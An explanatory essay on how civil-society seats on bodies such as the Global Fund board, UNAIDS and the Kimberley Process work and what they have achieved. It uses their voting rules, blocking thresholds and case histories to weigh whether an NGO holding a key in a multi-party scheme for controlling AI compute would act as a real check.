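# Civil-society seats on multistakeholder governance bodies and how they fared

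## What is a civil-society seat, and what would a key over AI compute be?

A civil-society seat is a place on a governing body reserved for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or for people the body's decisions affect. Only some of these seats carry a vote. NGOs can vote on the Global Fund's board, but not on the UNAIDS board, where they also have seats. In the Kimberley Process they are observers, and governments can take decisions without their consent.

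The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a foundation under Swiss law that raises money and pays for programmes against the three diseases. UNAIDS is the joint programme through which eleven United Nations agencies, its "cosponsors", coordinate their work on HIV. The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds that grew out of a meeting of southern African diamond-producing states in May 2000. By its own account, it aims to keep diamonds that rebel movements sell to finance war out of the legitimate trade. Every export needs a certificate, and participants may trade only with one another. By May 2026 it had 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counting as one participant, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026).

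Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would now like several parties, including an NGO, to share control of the computing power behind it. Whether that would do any good depends partly on engineering, and partly on how NGOs behave, and how others treat them, once they hold a formal place beside governments and companies. Multistakeholder governance bodies provide about three decades of experience on the second point.

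### Four levels of power

An observer may attend and usually speak, but decisions don't require the observer's agreement. *Kimberly Process certification* (2017), a copy of the Kimberley Process's core document, defines observers to include civil society, the diamond industry, international organisations and non-participating governments, all of whom attend the plenary (the scheme's decision-making meeting) by invitation. NGOs therefore have the same formal standing as the diamond traders they often criticise. IMPACT (2018), an NGO that has published a guide to the scheme, describes observers as active members of its working groups and review teams as well as of its plenaries. They can shape a draft or a finding before it reaches the governments, but only the governments have to agree on it.

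A member without a vote ranks one step above an observer. The UNAIDS board, called the Programme Coordinating Board (PCB), has representatives of 22 governments, and only those governments may vote, according to Corcoran's *Terms of Reference UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation*. Five NGOs also sit on the board, and UNAIDS's *NGO/civil society participation in PCB* confirms their "non-voting status". The UN agencies that make up the programme, which the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2019) calls "fully participating but non-voting", have no vote either, so the rule does not single out NGOs. The NGOs' seats are more secure than an observer's because a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created them, so they do not depend on an invitation to the next meeting.

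A voting member's choice counts towards the result. Under the Global Fund's (2016) bylaws, as amended in May 2022, the board has twenty voting members with one vote each. Two represent NGOs, one from developing and one from developed countries, and a third represents people who live with the diseases. The board first tries to reach consensus, which means that no entitled member objects. If that fails, any voting member may call for a vote, so a lone objector can prevent consensus but cannot stop the motion. Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who has a long history in the communities' constituency, became Vice-Chair in October 2026 according to the Global Fund's *Members*, but the Vice-Chair has no vote.

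The highest level is the power to block, which a single member may hold as a veto or several members may hold only jointly. In the Kimberley Process, each participating government can veto changes to the definition of conflict diamonds because these changes require consensus among all participants, as IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* explains. In November 2025, a small number of governments blocked a wider definition. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reported the "profound regret" of the World Diamond Council, an industry body with observer status. The European Union had wanted the definition to cover violence by state forces, and it too could only express regret, in a statement from its diplomatic service, EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025). The EU is a participant with its own veto, but a veto can only block changes, so it could not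 help the EU widen the definition.

None of the three bodies lets a civil-society seat block a decision alone. The Global Fund comes closest, since its three civil-society votes together are one short of blocking a motion when their whole voting group is present.

### Who fills the seat

No single NGO can speak for all the others, so most civil-society seats belong to a constituency, which is a group of organisations or states that shares a seat, or a block of seats, and chooses who fills it. Governments form constituencies too. On the Global Fund board, Japan and the Republic of Korea share one seat, and Canada, Switzerland and Australia share another. Each constituency there decides how to select its board member and an alternate, although the board may set minimum standards. The member normally serves for two years, and the bylaws require them to represent the constituency and, subject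 to that role, to act in good faith in the best interests of the Fund.

The member is supported by a delegation that reads the papers, consults the wider constituency and works out a position. *Call for membership to the Developing Country NGO Delegation*, from the Global Fund Advocates Network (GFAN), sets out who can join the delegation for developing-country NGOs. Applicants must live in a developing country and have at least five years of front-line NGO experience with one or more of the three diseases, and their employer must agree to release them for up to a quarter of their working time. Board documents begin to arrive some weeks before a meeting, and the delegation has to fit its consultation into those weeks (GFAN, 2025).

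The delegation does this work with very little money. Its only paid job is that of the focal point, who links it to the Fund's secretariat and supports its daily operations, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *CFP ToR Job Description 2026* (2026). Under a funding policy of the Global Fund (2016), the Fund pays for travel and subsistence at board meetings for three people from each delegation on the recipients' side of the board. On the donors' side, France sends its ambassador for global health and Britain a deputy permanent representative in Geneva, both of whom do board work as part of a salaried job. The NGO delegation has the same vote as these governments but is not as well prepared.

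UNAIDS separates nomination from approval. Under the ECOSOC resolution, which the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation quotes, NGOs determine who will represent them and the board then "shall formally approve" the nominees. In practice, the sitting delegates shortlist the applicants. A panel of two delegates and one outside civil-society representative from the region interviews them, and the full delegation chooses. This keeps governments out of the selection until the final approval, but it also lets sitting members largely choose their successors. An NGO that disagrees with the delegation's positions has few ways to change them. Short terms offset this somewhat by rotating the membership, and 88 organisations served on the delegation between 1995 and the end of 2021.

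An affected community is the group of people who live with the problem a body governs, such as people with HIV or residents of a diamond-mining area. The Global Fund gives affected communities a seat apart from the two NGO seats, and its bylaws require the holder to be a person living with HIV or to come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The case for a separate seat is that an organisation and the people it serves can want different things. A large NGO may run programmes with the Fund's grants and so have a stake in how they are distributed, while a patient's first concern is whether the clinic has the drugs. If the two shared one seat, the NGO would probably fill it most of the time because it has offices and policy staff.

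UNAIDS has not split its seats in this way. It says its five seats are for NGOs "including associations of people living with HIV", and the delegation speaks for both. Residents of mining areas have no seat of their own on IMPACT's list of Kimberley Process observers, which names a Civil Society Coalition, a development initiative and two associations, one of the diamond industry and one of African producers.

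### Why bodies create such seats

Officials most readily justify civil-society seats by the knowledge their holders bring. A health ministry's report may show only that a district has a clinic, while the people who use it know whether it turns away sex workers or ran out of tests in March. UNAIDS expects its NGO members to seek input from their communities and carry it to the board. In December 2025, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed told the board that its members' "lived experience, expertise and analysis" continued to shape UN thinking (UN, *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*). Such thanks are poor evidence of influence. In the same speech, she defended the Secretary-General's proposal to close UNAIDS by 2026, which the board rejected in October 2026 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

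A second reason is legitimacy. People accept a decision more readily if someone they trust took part in it, and a body that spends public money in poor countries has particular reason to care about this. The Global Fund's *Board* describes the mixed membership as an expression of partnership and shared responsibility. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* says the design was meant to give those who pay and those who run the programmes equal power. But a body can gain legitimacy from a seat whether or not the seat changes anything, so this motive can lead to tokenism, which means giving a group a seat that has no discernible effect on what the body decides.

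The most ambitious reason is that civil society should act as a check on governments and funders. The UNAIDS delegation counts the transparency and accountability of the board's decisions among its tasks, and the Kimberley Process credits its observers with a "pivotal role" in monitoring how well the scheme works. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, want civil society to become a "counterpower" in AI governance. They draw a comparison with the French Estates-General of 1789, where the Third Estate represented at least 97% of the population but had one vote out of three. The clergy and the nobility could outvote it whenever they agreed, which shows that how a body counts votes can matter more than whether a group is present. The commoners did eventually transform French government, as the essay stresses, but they did so after the formal rules had left them little prospect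 of reform.

### What a key would do

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and deployment is the use of the finished model, by a company's customers or by an army. Both take large amounts of compute for the most advanced systems, so whoever controls the compute controls something that every developer of such a system needs. Normally, a company that owns or rents enough compute can decide on its own to start a training run.

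Multi-party control would remove that discretion for the largest uses. Each of several keyholders would have a secret cryptographic key for signing requests. A machine can check these signatures, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The data centre's hardware or software would not start a protected action, such as a training run above a certain size, until it had received enough valid signatures. Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, meaning that at least k of the n keyholders must approve.

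Suppose five parties each hold a key: the company, its home government, a second government, an international agency and an NGO. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the company and its home government must persuade one other keyholder to approve a run. The NGO could provide the third key, but it could not stop the run by itself, because any three of the others would suffice. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the NGO could stop the run alone. "A key for civil society" could therefore mean a veto or something more like a vote, depending on how many keys are required.

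A key also differs from a board seat when its holder does nothing. The Global Fund board can act on a no-objection basis, under which a motion passes unless enough members object in time, whereas an action that requires a key is blocked until the holder uses it. An NGO with one paid employee and a few days to study a technical request would either block the action by default or sign something it had not understood, and it would be under heavy pressure to sign. A key gives its holder no right to see test results, question the developer or bargain over conditions unless the designers add those rights. A UNAIDS seat is nearly the reverse, because its holder can take part in the discussion but cannot vote.

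The main argument for including an NGO among the keyholders is that a company and a government may not check each other. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro point out that governments depend on AI companies for expertise and hope for growth from them, and that international competition may tempt states to align their strategies with the companies' interests. They are writing about AI policy in general, but the point also applies to keys. If two keyholders want the same thing, requiring both keys adds no check beyond requiring one. An NGO with no share in the profits and no army would, in principle, have different reasons for saying yes or no.

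The objections are that no electorate chooses an NGO, its funders may have interests of their own, and it may lack staff who can judge a training run. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro themselves list sustainable funding among the things civil society still needs to stay independent.

Experience from the older bodies can help show whether, and under what conditions, a formal place for civil society restrains stronger parties. In these cases, the stronger parties are donors who can withhold money and governments that can block a reform or ignore a finding. The owner of a large data centre could similarly avoid restraint if it could move the work to machines that need no one else's key. This experience cannot settle how to build a system of such keys, because the older bodies decide about grants, policies and trade certificates, and data centres don't need their approval to run.

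## When can a minority of seats stop a decision?

A minority can stop a decision when the members outside it are too few to pass it. How large the minority must be depends on how many members attend and what share of them has to agree. Suppose that n voting members are present and that a motion needs a share q of their votes. The number of votes it needs, m, is then

m = q × n, rounded up to a whole number,

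and the blocking minority, b, is

b = n − m + 1.

If a body has n members and a motion needs m votes to pass, n − m + 1 members can block it by voting no. With nine members and a two-thirds rule, a motion needs six votes, so blocking it takes four opponents, because three would still leave six members to pass it. Under a simple majority rule, m is the first whole number above half of n.

The formula counts only votes, and the NGOs on the UNAIDS board and the observers in the Kimberley Process have none, so they cannot form a blocking minority, however many object. The same formula applies to cryptographic keys. If an action needs approval from k of n keyholders, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by withholding approval.

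### Two groups of ten

The three civil-society seats on the Global Fund board each carry one of its twenty votes, which the bylaws split equally between two groups. The donor group has eight seats for donors, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries and the three for civil society. If the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of those present in each group. A board paper from the Global Fund (2026) still treats this as the standard threshold.

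The table applies the formula to the implementer group, on the assumption that all three civil-society members attend and vote together.

| Implementers present | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Allies the three need to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A quorum requires a majority of each group, which is six members, plus the chair or the vice-chair. If all members attend and the three civil-society members vote against a motion, it passes only if all seven developing-country members support it. If two of those seven are missing, the three can block the motion on their own. But they can't plan on this, since every member may have an alternate who votes in their place.

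To block a motion, the three civil-society members need a fourth vote against it from the implementer group, to which they belong. If they and three donors oppose a motion, it passes by 14 votes to 6, because seven of the ten members in each group still support it. If four implementers oppose it and everyone else supports it, it fails despite a vote of 16 to 4 in favour, because only six of the ten implementers support it. The NGOs may therefore have to seek the fourth vote from a government whose health ministry they criticise at home.

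The separate count also protects the three seats when the board grows. The Global Fund's *Additional Donor Seat* (2005) raised the number of votes from nineteen to twenty by giving donors an eighth seat. The new seat would have diluted everyone else's vote in a single pool, but under the two-group rule it did not change the count among the implementers.

### Abstention, absence and silence

An abstention probably has the same effect as a vote against. The bylaws require two-thirds of "those present", and a member who abstains is still present, so if three of ten implementers abstain, the motion still needs seven votes. But the bylaws do not mention abstentions. The operating procedures in the Global Fund's *Enhanced Governance Structure and Revised Core Documents*, which the board approved in 2016, require the record to show who abstained but do not say how to count them. If the board left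 abstainers out of the count, five of the remaining seven votes would be enough. The Global Fund's *Revisions to the Board and Committee Operating Procedures* (2022) amended these procedures again, so some details may have changed.

Boycotting a meeting is a less effective way to stop a decision than attending and voting no. If the three civil-society members boycott a meeting that all the others attend, the seven implementers still form a quorum, and five of them can pass a motion. If the three attend and vote no, the motion needs all seven implementers' votes.

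Between meetings, the effect of not replying depends on the procedure. Under the 2016 procedures, a motion put to an electronic vote needs the support of two-thirds of each group, and the rule does not add "of those present". Read literally, this means seven of a group's ten members must vote in favour, however many reply, so a member who does not reply helps to block the motion. Members normally have at least ten working days to vote and cannot amend the text. Garmaise, in *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting*, argued that the system suited routine decisions but worked badly for controversial ones, such as declining a request to continue a grant.

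When the board acts on a no-objection basis, silence counts as consent. Stopping a motion takes four objections from one group, however many members attend, so the three civil-society members always need an ally. The bylaws make an exception for a motion to refuse funding, which passes unless four members of *each* group object. To block such a motion, the three would need one more implementer and four members of the donor group.

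### The same three seats under other rules

Each row of the next table applies a different decision rule to the three seats, with all twenty members present. The last column shows how many other members the three would need to pass their own motion.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Allies needed to block | Allies needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of each group | 7 in each | 4 in either | 1 implementer | 4 implementers and 7 donors |
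| Two-thirds of all 20 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Simple majority of all 20 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Consensus | no objection | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Under a simple majority, the ten members of the donor group and a single implementer could pass a motion against the other nine implementers. The three civil-society members would hold 15% of the votes, and opponents would need half the board to block a motion. Under consensus, any one of the three could block a motion alone, but so could any of the other seventeen members, which makes reforms harder to pass. Governments in the Kimberley Process used this power in 2025 to block a wider definition of conflict diamonds, and civil-society constituencies hold a comparable veto on a few other bodies.

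The Global Fund itself moves between several of these rules when it chooses its executive director. Members first rank the finalists by points over several rounds until one candidate remains, and the board then votes yes or no on that person. The usual two-thirds of each group must agree. If they do not, the Global Fund's contingency procedure, which the board approved in 2017 and kept for the 2026 selection, lowers the threshold in steps:

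- Two-thirds of the full board, with a simple majority in each group. The three civil-society members could now block the candidate with two more implementers, or with four allies from anywhere on the board.
- Two-thirds of the full board, whatever the group. The three need four allies.
- More than half of the full board. The three need seven.

The candidate stays the same throughout, so a coalition that blocks the first vote cannot put anyone else forward, and it has to grow at almost every step to keep blocking. All members know this beforehand, so threatening to block the first vote gives a minority less power than the two-thirds rule suggests. The paper argues for settling the procedure in advance because, during a deadlock, members' views of the candidate could influence a decision about the rules.

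### A fund that chose the simple majority

The Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), a Geneva foundation that pays for local work against violent extremism, considered a two-group voting rule and dropped it. According to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2014), an earlier framework document had included a proposal to divide voting members into one group of donors, companies and foundations and another of implementing countries and two NGO representatives, with a majority of each needed to pass a motion. The secretariat proposed using a simple majority of all voting members present "initially, for the sake of simplicity", and the board adopted that rule at its first meeting.

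GCERF's new board had fifteen votes: five for countries that receive its money, five for donors, and one each for civil society, policy institutes, companies, foundations and the Swiss host. With everyone present, it took eight votes to pass or block a motion, so the civil-society member needed seven allies either way. If GCERF had instead kept the two groups and put its five recipient countries with two NGOs, that group would have had seven votes. Four votes could have blocked a motion, so the two NGOs would have needed only two allies.

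The secretariat had a point about simplicity, because a two-group rule requires a board to assign each seat to a group, and a host government or a research institute fits neither well. The simple majority also helps an NGO that wants to change something, since it can look for votes anywhere and needs no minimum from the donors. But it greatly weakened any seat that wanted to block a decision. GCERF's *Bylaws* (2023) keep the simple majority, although it was meant to apply "initially", and civil society now shares its one vote with the policy institutes.

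GCERF's civil-society member holds a veto in one procedure. In exceptional circumstances, the chair may ask the board to approve a decision electronically, and one member's objection blocks approval unless that member withdraws it. The board can still take the same decision at a meeting, where eight votes always suffice, so the objector gains only a debate and some delay.

### Why blocking is not the same as reforming

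Blocking a motion keeps the existing policy in place, which helps an NGO that wants to protect that policy but is of little use to one that wants a new policy. On the Global Fund board, the three civil-society members need one ally to stop a motion and eleven to pass one, including seven from the donor group.

The effect of blocking a motion also depends on what the motion proposes. If the board rejects a change to its strategy, the old strategy continues. If it rejects a grant, a clinic may run out of drugs, which NGOs that work with patients will seldom want. Even when they object to only part of a package, they may be unable to vote against that part alone. Under the procedures of the Global Fund (2011), the board ordinarily had to vote on a committee's funding recommendation as a whole, so opposing one grant meant opposing every grant in the recommendation.

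Getting a proposal to a vote is harder than voting against one. Under the Global Fund's 2016 procedures, a motion needs a second member's support before the board may debate it. A member who wants to add a motion to the agenda must send it to the secretariat at least a week before the meeting (in 2011, a day was enough). The chair and vice-chair then decide whether to admit it. Amendments to a committee's draft must arrive 48 hours before the meeting. If the committee's leaders find that an amendment departs from what the committee intended, the board must first vote on whether to consider it.

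These rules favour whoever writes the first draft, which on this board is usually a committee. The procedures state as a general principle that the board should change committee drafts as little as possible. A committee seat may therefore help a reform more than a board vote. The 2016 structure gave the Strategy Committee ten voting members, five from each side, and GFAN (2025) lists two people from the civil-society delegations on it. If the committee's size has not changed, civil society has 20% of the votes there, compared with 15% on the board, and can use them while the text is still being drafted.

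### How votes that nobody casts can change a text

A group that never votes no can still influence a decision if the people who draft it count votes in advance. Suppose a donor government drafts a motion and learns that the three civil-society members will oppose one clause. With all ten implementers present, the donor needs all seven developing-country members to vote yes. If six are firm and the seventh is doubtful, the donor can bargain with the seventh or rewrite the clause. Rewriting may well be easier, and it protects the motion if another government changes its mind. All ten then vote yes, and the minutes don't record the dispute.

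The Global Fund's procedures allow this kind of bargaining. According to GFAN, delegations circulate short position statements in the days before a meeting to see where they differ. The civil-society delegations meet to agree on what they want, then seek support among donors, implementing governments, foundations and companies, and sometimes the delegations agree on amendments before any vote. The 2011 procedures also let the chair call an informal show of hands to gauge how far the board was from consensus, and then encourage amendments or postpone the matter to the next meeting.

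This is good evidence that members can count votes beforehand, but weaker evidence that counting them wins concessions for NGOs. GFAN is an advocacy network whose director belongs to one of the NGO delegations, and it describes how the bargaining works without measuring the results.

There are also reasons to expect the concessions to be modest. A sponsor will not concede more for the three votes than it would have to concede to secure the doubtful seventh government. The three seats belong to separate delegations, and GFAN reports that they do not always agree on a joint position. If one of them supports the motion, the other two need two allies instead of one to block it. A threat to block also has to be believable, and donors who know that an NGO wants the grants to go out can expect it to vote for an imperfect package.

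Civil-society members may therefore have had a great deal of influence on a unanimous decision, or none. The three members may have won the clause they wanted, or they may have given up because they could not find a fourth vote. To tell which happened, one has to compare the first draft with the text that passed and find out who asked for the changes.

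## What have the NGO and community votes on the Global Fund board achieved?

The three civil-society delegations on the Global Fund board have had some successes, mostly where developing-country governments wanted the same thing. There is no documented case of a motion that failed because of their votes. Each delegation has one vote, and the three need one ally among the implementers to block a motion.

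The delegations represent different groups. The Developed Country NGO Delegation draws its members from organisations in countries that cannot receive the Fund's grants. The Developing Country NGO Delegation (2026) elects its board member at a retreat, and in July 2026 chose Anushiya Karunanithy of the Malaysian AIDS Council for the next two years. The Communities delegation represents people who live with the diseases. Its board member, Anil StClair Padavatan, runs health programmes for a transgender rights organisation in South Africa.

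### How the Communities delegation got its vote

The Communities delegation began with a seat but no vote. In early 2004 the board had eighteen voting members in two groups of nine, and only two represented NGOs. Rivers reported in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, written for the independent Fund watchdog Aidspan, that a growing number of board members disliked this arrangement. In March 2004 the board asked a committee to find a way to give the delegation a vote.

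Members informally discussed two ideas. The simpler one was to give the Communities delegation a vote and balance it with another donor seat. The other was to split the board into three groups of seven: donor governments, recipient governments, and a civil-society group that would include companies and foundations. A motion would then have needed four votes from each group.

On 30 June 2004 the board made the Communities delegation a full voting member with immediate effect, according to the Global Fund's *Voting Rights for Communities* (2004). It also announced that it would add a donor seat to balance the new vote once enough new money arrived, and it added that seat the following year.

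The new vote reduced the number of allies civil society needed to block a motion from two to one. When the implementer group had nine members, four votes could block a motion, and the two NGO members held two. Four votes were still enough when the group grew to ten, but civil society now held three votes. Under the three-group plan, where four of seven votes could block, it would also have needed one ally, but it could have looked for that ally among companies and foundations rather than governments.

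### The dispute over the fifth funding round

In 2004 the Fund still awarded grants in rounds. Countries applied at the same time, an independent Technical Review Panel judged the applications, and the board approved those the panel recommended. Rounds had come roughly eight months apart. In November 2004, at a meeting in Arusha, Tanzania, the board had to decide when to launch the fifth round.

The United States wanted to delay a new round of grants. Its delegation sent some board members a memo, quoted at length in Rivers (2004), *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Board Meeting*, arguing that too many existing grants were in trouble, that the Fund had no money for new ones, and that the end of 2005 would be a better time. US embassies also lobbied board members in their home countries, according to The Advocate's *Bush administration urges Global Fund delay new grants* (2004). Asia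 Russell of the activist group Health GAP, who attended as part of the Developed Country NGO delegation, replied that Washington feared a new round would put it under pressure to pay its share.

The NGO members wanted to launch the round at once and approve grants in July 2005. Developing-country governments and the Fund's secretariat wanted the same, according to Rivers in *Future Grants*. But renewing existing grants would cost $1.31 billion in 2005, $285 million more than donors had so far promised for that year. Supporters of the round expected further pledges to close the gap.

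Every board member voted for a compromise under which the Fund would invite applications in March 2005 and approve grants at the end of September. (The formal decision, the Global Fund's *Round 5* (2004), gives July for the approvals, but a Global Fund news release (2004) gives September, when the board did approve them.) The NGOs got approvals about two months later than they had asked for, while the United States had sought a delay of six to twelve months.

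The civil-society votes probably did not decide this. A motion needed seven of the ten implementer votes, and the seven developing-country governments, which all wanted a launch, could supply them. The donor group then had nine members, and any four could block a motion. The United States apparently had the backing of Japan and France, which made three of the four votes needed if each cast one, but Canada had indicated before the meeting that it disagreed with the US position.

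The compromise also reflected the priorities of developing-country governments, which insisted on an immediate launch but did not feel strongly about the month in which the board approved grants. It kept the immediate launch but dropped the July date for approving grants. Rivers noted that these governments had sometimes declined to back the NGOs' more progressive positions, so the NGOs could not count on their support.

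NGOs and affected communities may have had more influence before the meeting. In July 2004, 400 people attended the Fund's first Partnership Forum, an advisory gathering in Bangkok, and a large majority of the delegates called for a new round in November or early in 2005. Rivers (2004) judged in *Governance* that the Forum's views "definitely were a factor" in the board's decision. The Forum included many kinds of participant, so the NGOs cannot claim all the credit.

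Winning the round also did not bring in the money to pay for it. In September 2005 the board approved 26 grants costing $382 million over two years, according to Aidspan's *Global Fund Approves Fifth Round of Grants*. It provisionally approved another 37, worth $344 million, which would lapse unless donors pledged enough by the end of June 2006.

### Who sits on the national committees

A less famous dispute from the same year is probably better evidence of what civil society can win. In each recipient country, a committee called a country coordinating mechanism prepares the application to the Fund. Governments could dominate these committees, so in June 2004 a board committee proposed eight binding requirements. Under these, each country committee would have to draw at least 40% of its members from outside government, let NGOs and other non-government sectors choose their own representatives,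 and show that its members included people affected by the diseases.

Rivers reported in *Key Decisions Made by Global Fund Board* that the board turned all eight requirements into recommendations. It did this at the same meeting where it gave the Communities delegation a vote. A month later, the Partnership Forum objected strongly and asked for a new resolution.

In November the board made some of the requirements binding after all. According to Rivers in *Board Meeting Highlights*, an application from a committee that broke them could apparently now fail however good it was. This changed existing policy, so blocking power would not have been enough to achieve it. It also strengthened the position of NGOs in the countries where the money is spent. There is no record of who voted for the change, and the board did not restore every requirement.

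In Arusha, the board also adopted a version of a rule the United States had supported, which let any four members of either group block the renewal of an individual grant. Rivers had warned that the rule might politicise decisions the board had until then taken as a package, and he pointed to American complaints about grants to Cuba, Iran and other countries. In principle, the rule also let the three civil-society delegations and one ally stop a renewal, though they would rarely want to.

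### What votes can do when the money is gone

In November 2011 the board cancelled its eleventh funding round because donors had not provided enough money. It replaced the round with a smaller transitional scheme that paid for essential services whose grants were about to run out. Without a record of how each delegation voted, it is hard to say whether the NGOs accepted the cancellation or were outvoted. Defeating the motion would have kept the round open without providing money for its grants.

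The NGO delegations faced the same difficulty in 2025. According to the Developed Country NGO Delegation, the secretariat told board members shortly before their May meeting that donors had yet to pay an estimated 42% of their pledges, or $6.13 billion. To avoid running out of cash, the secretariat proposed slowing down grants the board had already approved, cutting some of them and concentrating the rest on "life-saving" services.

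The board did not vote on these cuts at the meeting. The Global Fund's *Report of the 53rd Board Meeting* (2025) lists three decisions. Two approved the agenda and a rapporteur, and the third concerned the terms of the Technical Review Panel. The secretariat would only report each country's revised budget to the board and its Strategy Committee. The delegations' votes gave them no direct control over the cuts, so they had to rely on persuasion.

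The table compares the main requests of the Developed Country NGO Delegation with the responses in the Fund's reports of May 2025 and February 2026. The delegation had prepared joint positions with the other two civil-society delegations.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Count work that helps people reach treatment, such as fighting discrimination, as life-saving | The secretariat included access in its definition, but called treatment the most essential element and left the final choice to countries |
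| Involve civil society in each country's revisions | The secretariat promised to involve the whole national committee and to consider extra monitoring where there were problems; it kept its target of finishing by the end of September |
| Let the Technical Review Panel examine large changes, and grants in countries whose committees do not function | The panel would advise on the general approach and review only some revisions |
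| Hold an extra online board session in June 2025 | The chair promised a final report on the revisions and a call |
| Fund community organisations directly | The executive director promised to consider it; in February 2026 the secretariat argued against it |

The delegations' biggest win was on the definition of "life-saving". Several board members had feared that governments would take it to mean only drugs and tests, and the secretariat ruled out that reading in principle. It is uncertain how much protection this gave. Country budgets fell by $1.4 billion, according to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026). The executive director told the board that the partnership had protected core services and the most vulnerable people. Some constituencies replied that the cuts had fallen disproportionately on key and vulnerable populations, the Fund's term for groups such as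 sex workers who face a high risk of disease and poor access to care.

The delegations met open resistance on direct funding. The secretariat argued that long-term outside money could discourage governments from paying for community organisations themselves, and that bypassing national committees risked a backlash. It instead offered a Rapid Community Protection Fund, which can support a group for up to three months when other mechanisms fail. Several constituencies welcomed the fund but considered it insufficient. Some had also pointed out that money routed through governments protects communities poorly in countries with restrictive laws.

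### Committees, joint positions and the vice-chair

The delegations also work through the board's committees, where they can commit to a position too early. In the Strategy Committee in March 2025, the Developed Country NGO Delegation supported changes to the Technical Review Panel's role before it knew how extensive the grant revisions would be. By May it worried that the panel would be too little involved in the revisions, but it had already approved the changes.

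Sometimes the board later approves a text that includes what a delegation requested. In May 2025 the Developing Country NGO Delegation said it had been asking the Fund to include human rights and gender equality in its statements of how much risk it will accept. In July 2026 the board approved a new risk framework whose definition of "program risk" includes both, along with community systems. The delegation welcomed the definition in its *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) but wanted the rationale for it to recognise communities' work more explicitly. The sequence suggests the delegation had some influence, though other members may have asked for the same thing.

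Civil society has also held the vice-chair. In March 2004 the board unanimously elected Helene Rossert, who represented the developed-country NGOs and led the French organisation AIDES. Most people had expected India's health minister, Sushma Swaraj, to get more votes, partly because some governments felt it was India's turn. She withdrew just before the vote and said the board should unite behind one candidate.

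In June 2026 the board appointed Javier Hourcade Bellocq, a sitting board member, as vice-chair for three years from late October (Global Fund, 2026). He had represented the Communities delegation on the board, sat on the Strategy Committee and served on the Technical Review Panel. He also chaired the Global Network of People Living with HIV. A nomination committee had looked for the best pair of leaders, and the board appointed Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as chair alongside him.

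His election shows that a majority of governments and donors can trust someone with this background, but it gives the Communities delegation no additional vote. Under the Global Fund's bylaws, the vice-chair acts in a personal capacity. He and the chair may make urgent decisions together between meetings, and the chair decides if they disagree. He has also worked in the constituency of Latin American and Caribbean governments, so his background is not only in civil society.

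The delegations' informal influence depends on having enough people to read papers and talk to other members. In July 2026 the board discussed making its work cheaper and faster. Many constituencies warned against shrinking delegations or moving work outside formal meetings before assessing the effect on those with few resources. A smaller NGO delegation would keep its vote but have fewer people to find the ally it needs.

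### Have these votes ever stopped a motion?

The closest thing to a claim that affected communities defeated the donors is an interview with Asia Russell in VOA's *Global Fund To Fight AIDS Announces Grants, But Funds Remains Short* (2003). After an October 2003 board meeting in Thailand, Russell said that the members most affected by the diseases had overcome objections from the United States and other donors, who wanted to delay the next round of grants. But Russell was campaigning for the round, she did not describe a vote, and the Communities delegation could not yet vote. Even by her account, these members kept a plan going and did not block one.

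Proposals do fail on this board, but the published accounts often don't show who stopped them. In June 2004 members could not agree on procedures for accepting donated goods instead of money, and Rivers reported the failure without naming the objectors. In July 2026 the secretariat proposed to redesign how the Fund evaluates its own work. Concern about the independence of the new system was widespread. The board took no decision, and the secretariat took the proposal back to revise it. The Developing Country NGO Delegation was one of many critics, and had complained that the plan largely left out the Technical Review Panel.

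The lack of recorded defeats is weak evidence about how much power the delegations have. A board that seeks consensus records few defeats because sponsors can rewrite or withdraw a doubtful proposal before anyone calls a vote, much as Swaraj withdrew her candidacy. The official reports make influence still harder to trace because they attribute most comments to "some Board members" or "one constituency".

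### The African vote against the 2021 strategy

A divided board vote in 2021 shows how much the three seats can matter. At an extraordinary meeting on 22 July, the board approved the framework for its next strategy, although the two African constituencies, one for eastern and southern Africa and one for western and central Africa, voted against it.

The African constituencies explained their votes the same day in Aidspan's *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework* (2021). They argued that the framework ignored the governments that deliver most health care in their countries and manage a substantial share of the grants. They also wanted a separate allocation for health systems and a better balance between financial controls and results, since procedures that suit South Africa may not suit Burkina Faso. They had been raising these points since a forum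 in March. After losing the vote, they had an assurance that the more detailed strategy text would address their concerns.

Their account does not state how the NGO and community delegations voted, but at most one of the three civil-society members could have voted no. The two African no votes were two short of a blocking minority under the two-thirds rule, so two more would have defeated the framework.

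If all ten implementers attended and the board counted abstentions as it probably should, the framework needed seven votes from the eight members other than the two African members. Only five of those eight represented governments, so at least two of the three civil-society delegations must have voted yes. In that case, civil-society votes were decisive in passing a strategy that the representatives of most African governments opposed. The delegations' reasons are not on record, so their votes do not show that they rejected the African arguments.

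### Can an NGO speak for an African country?

The vote is part of a longer dispute about who represents Africa. The African Constituencies hold two of the ten implementer seats and want at least one more voting seat, since the continent receives more than 70% of the Fund's money. Their regions have 70% of people living with HIV and 96% of malaria cases worldwide.

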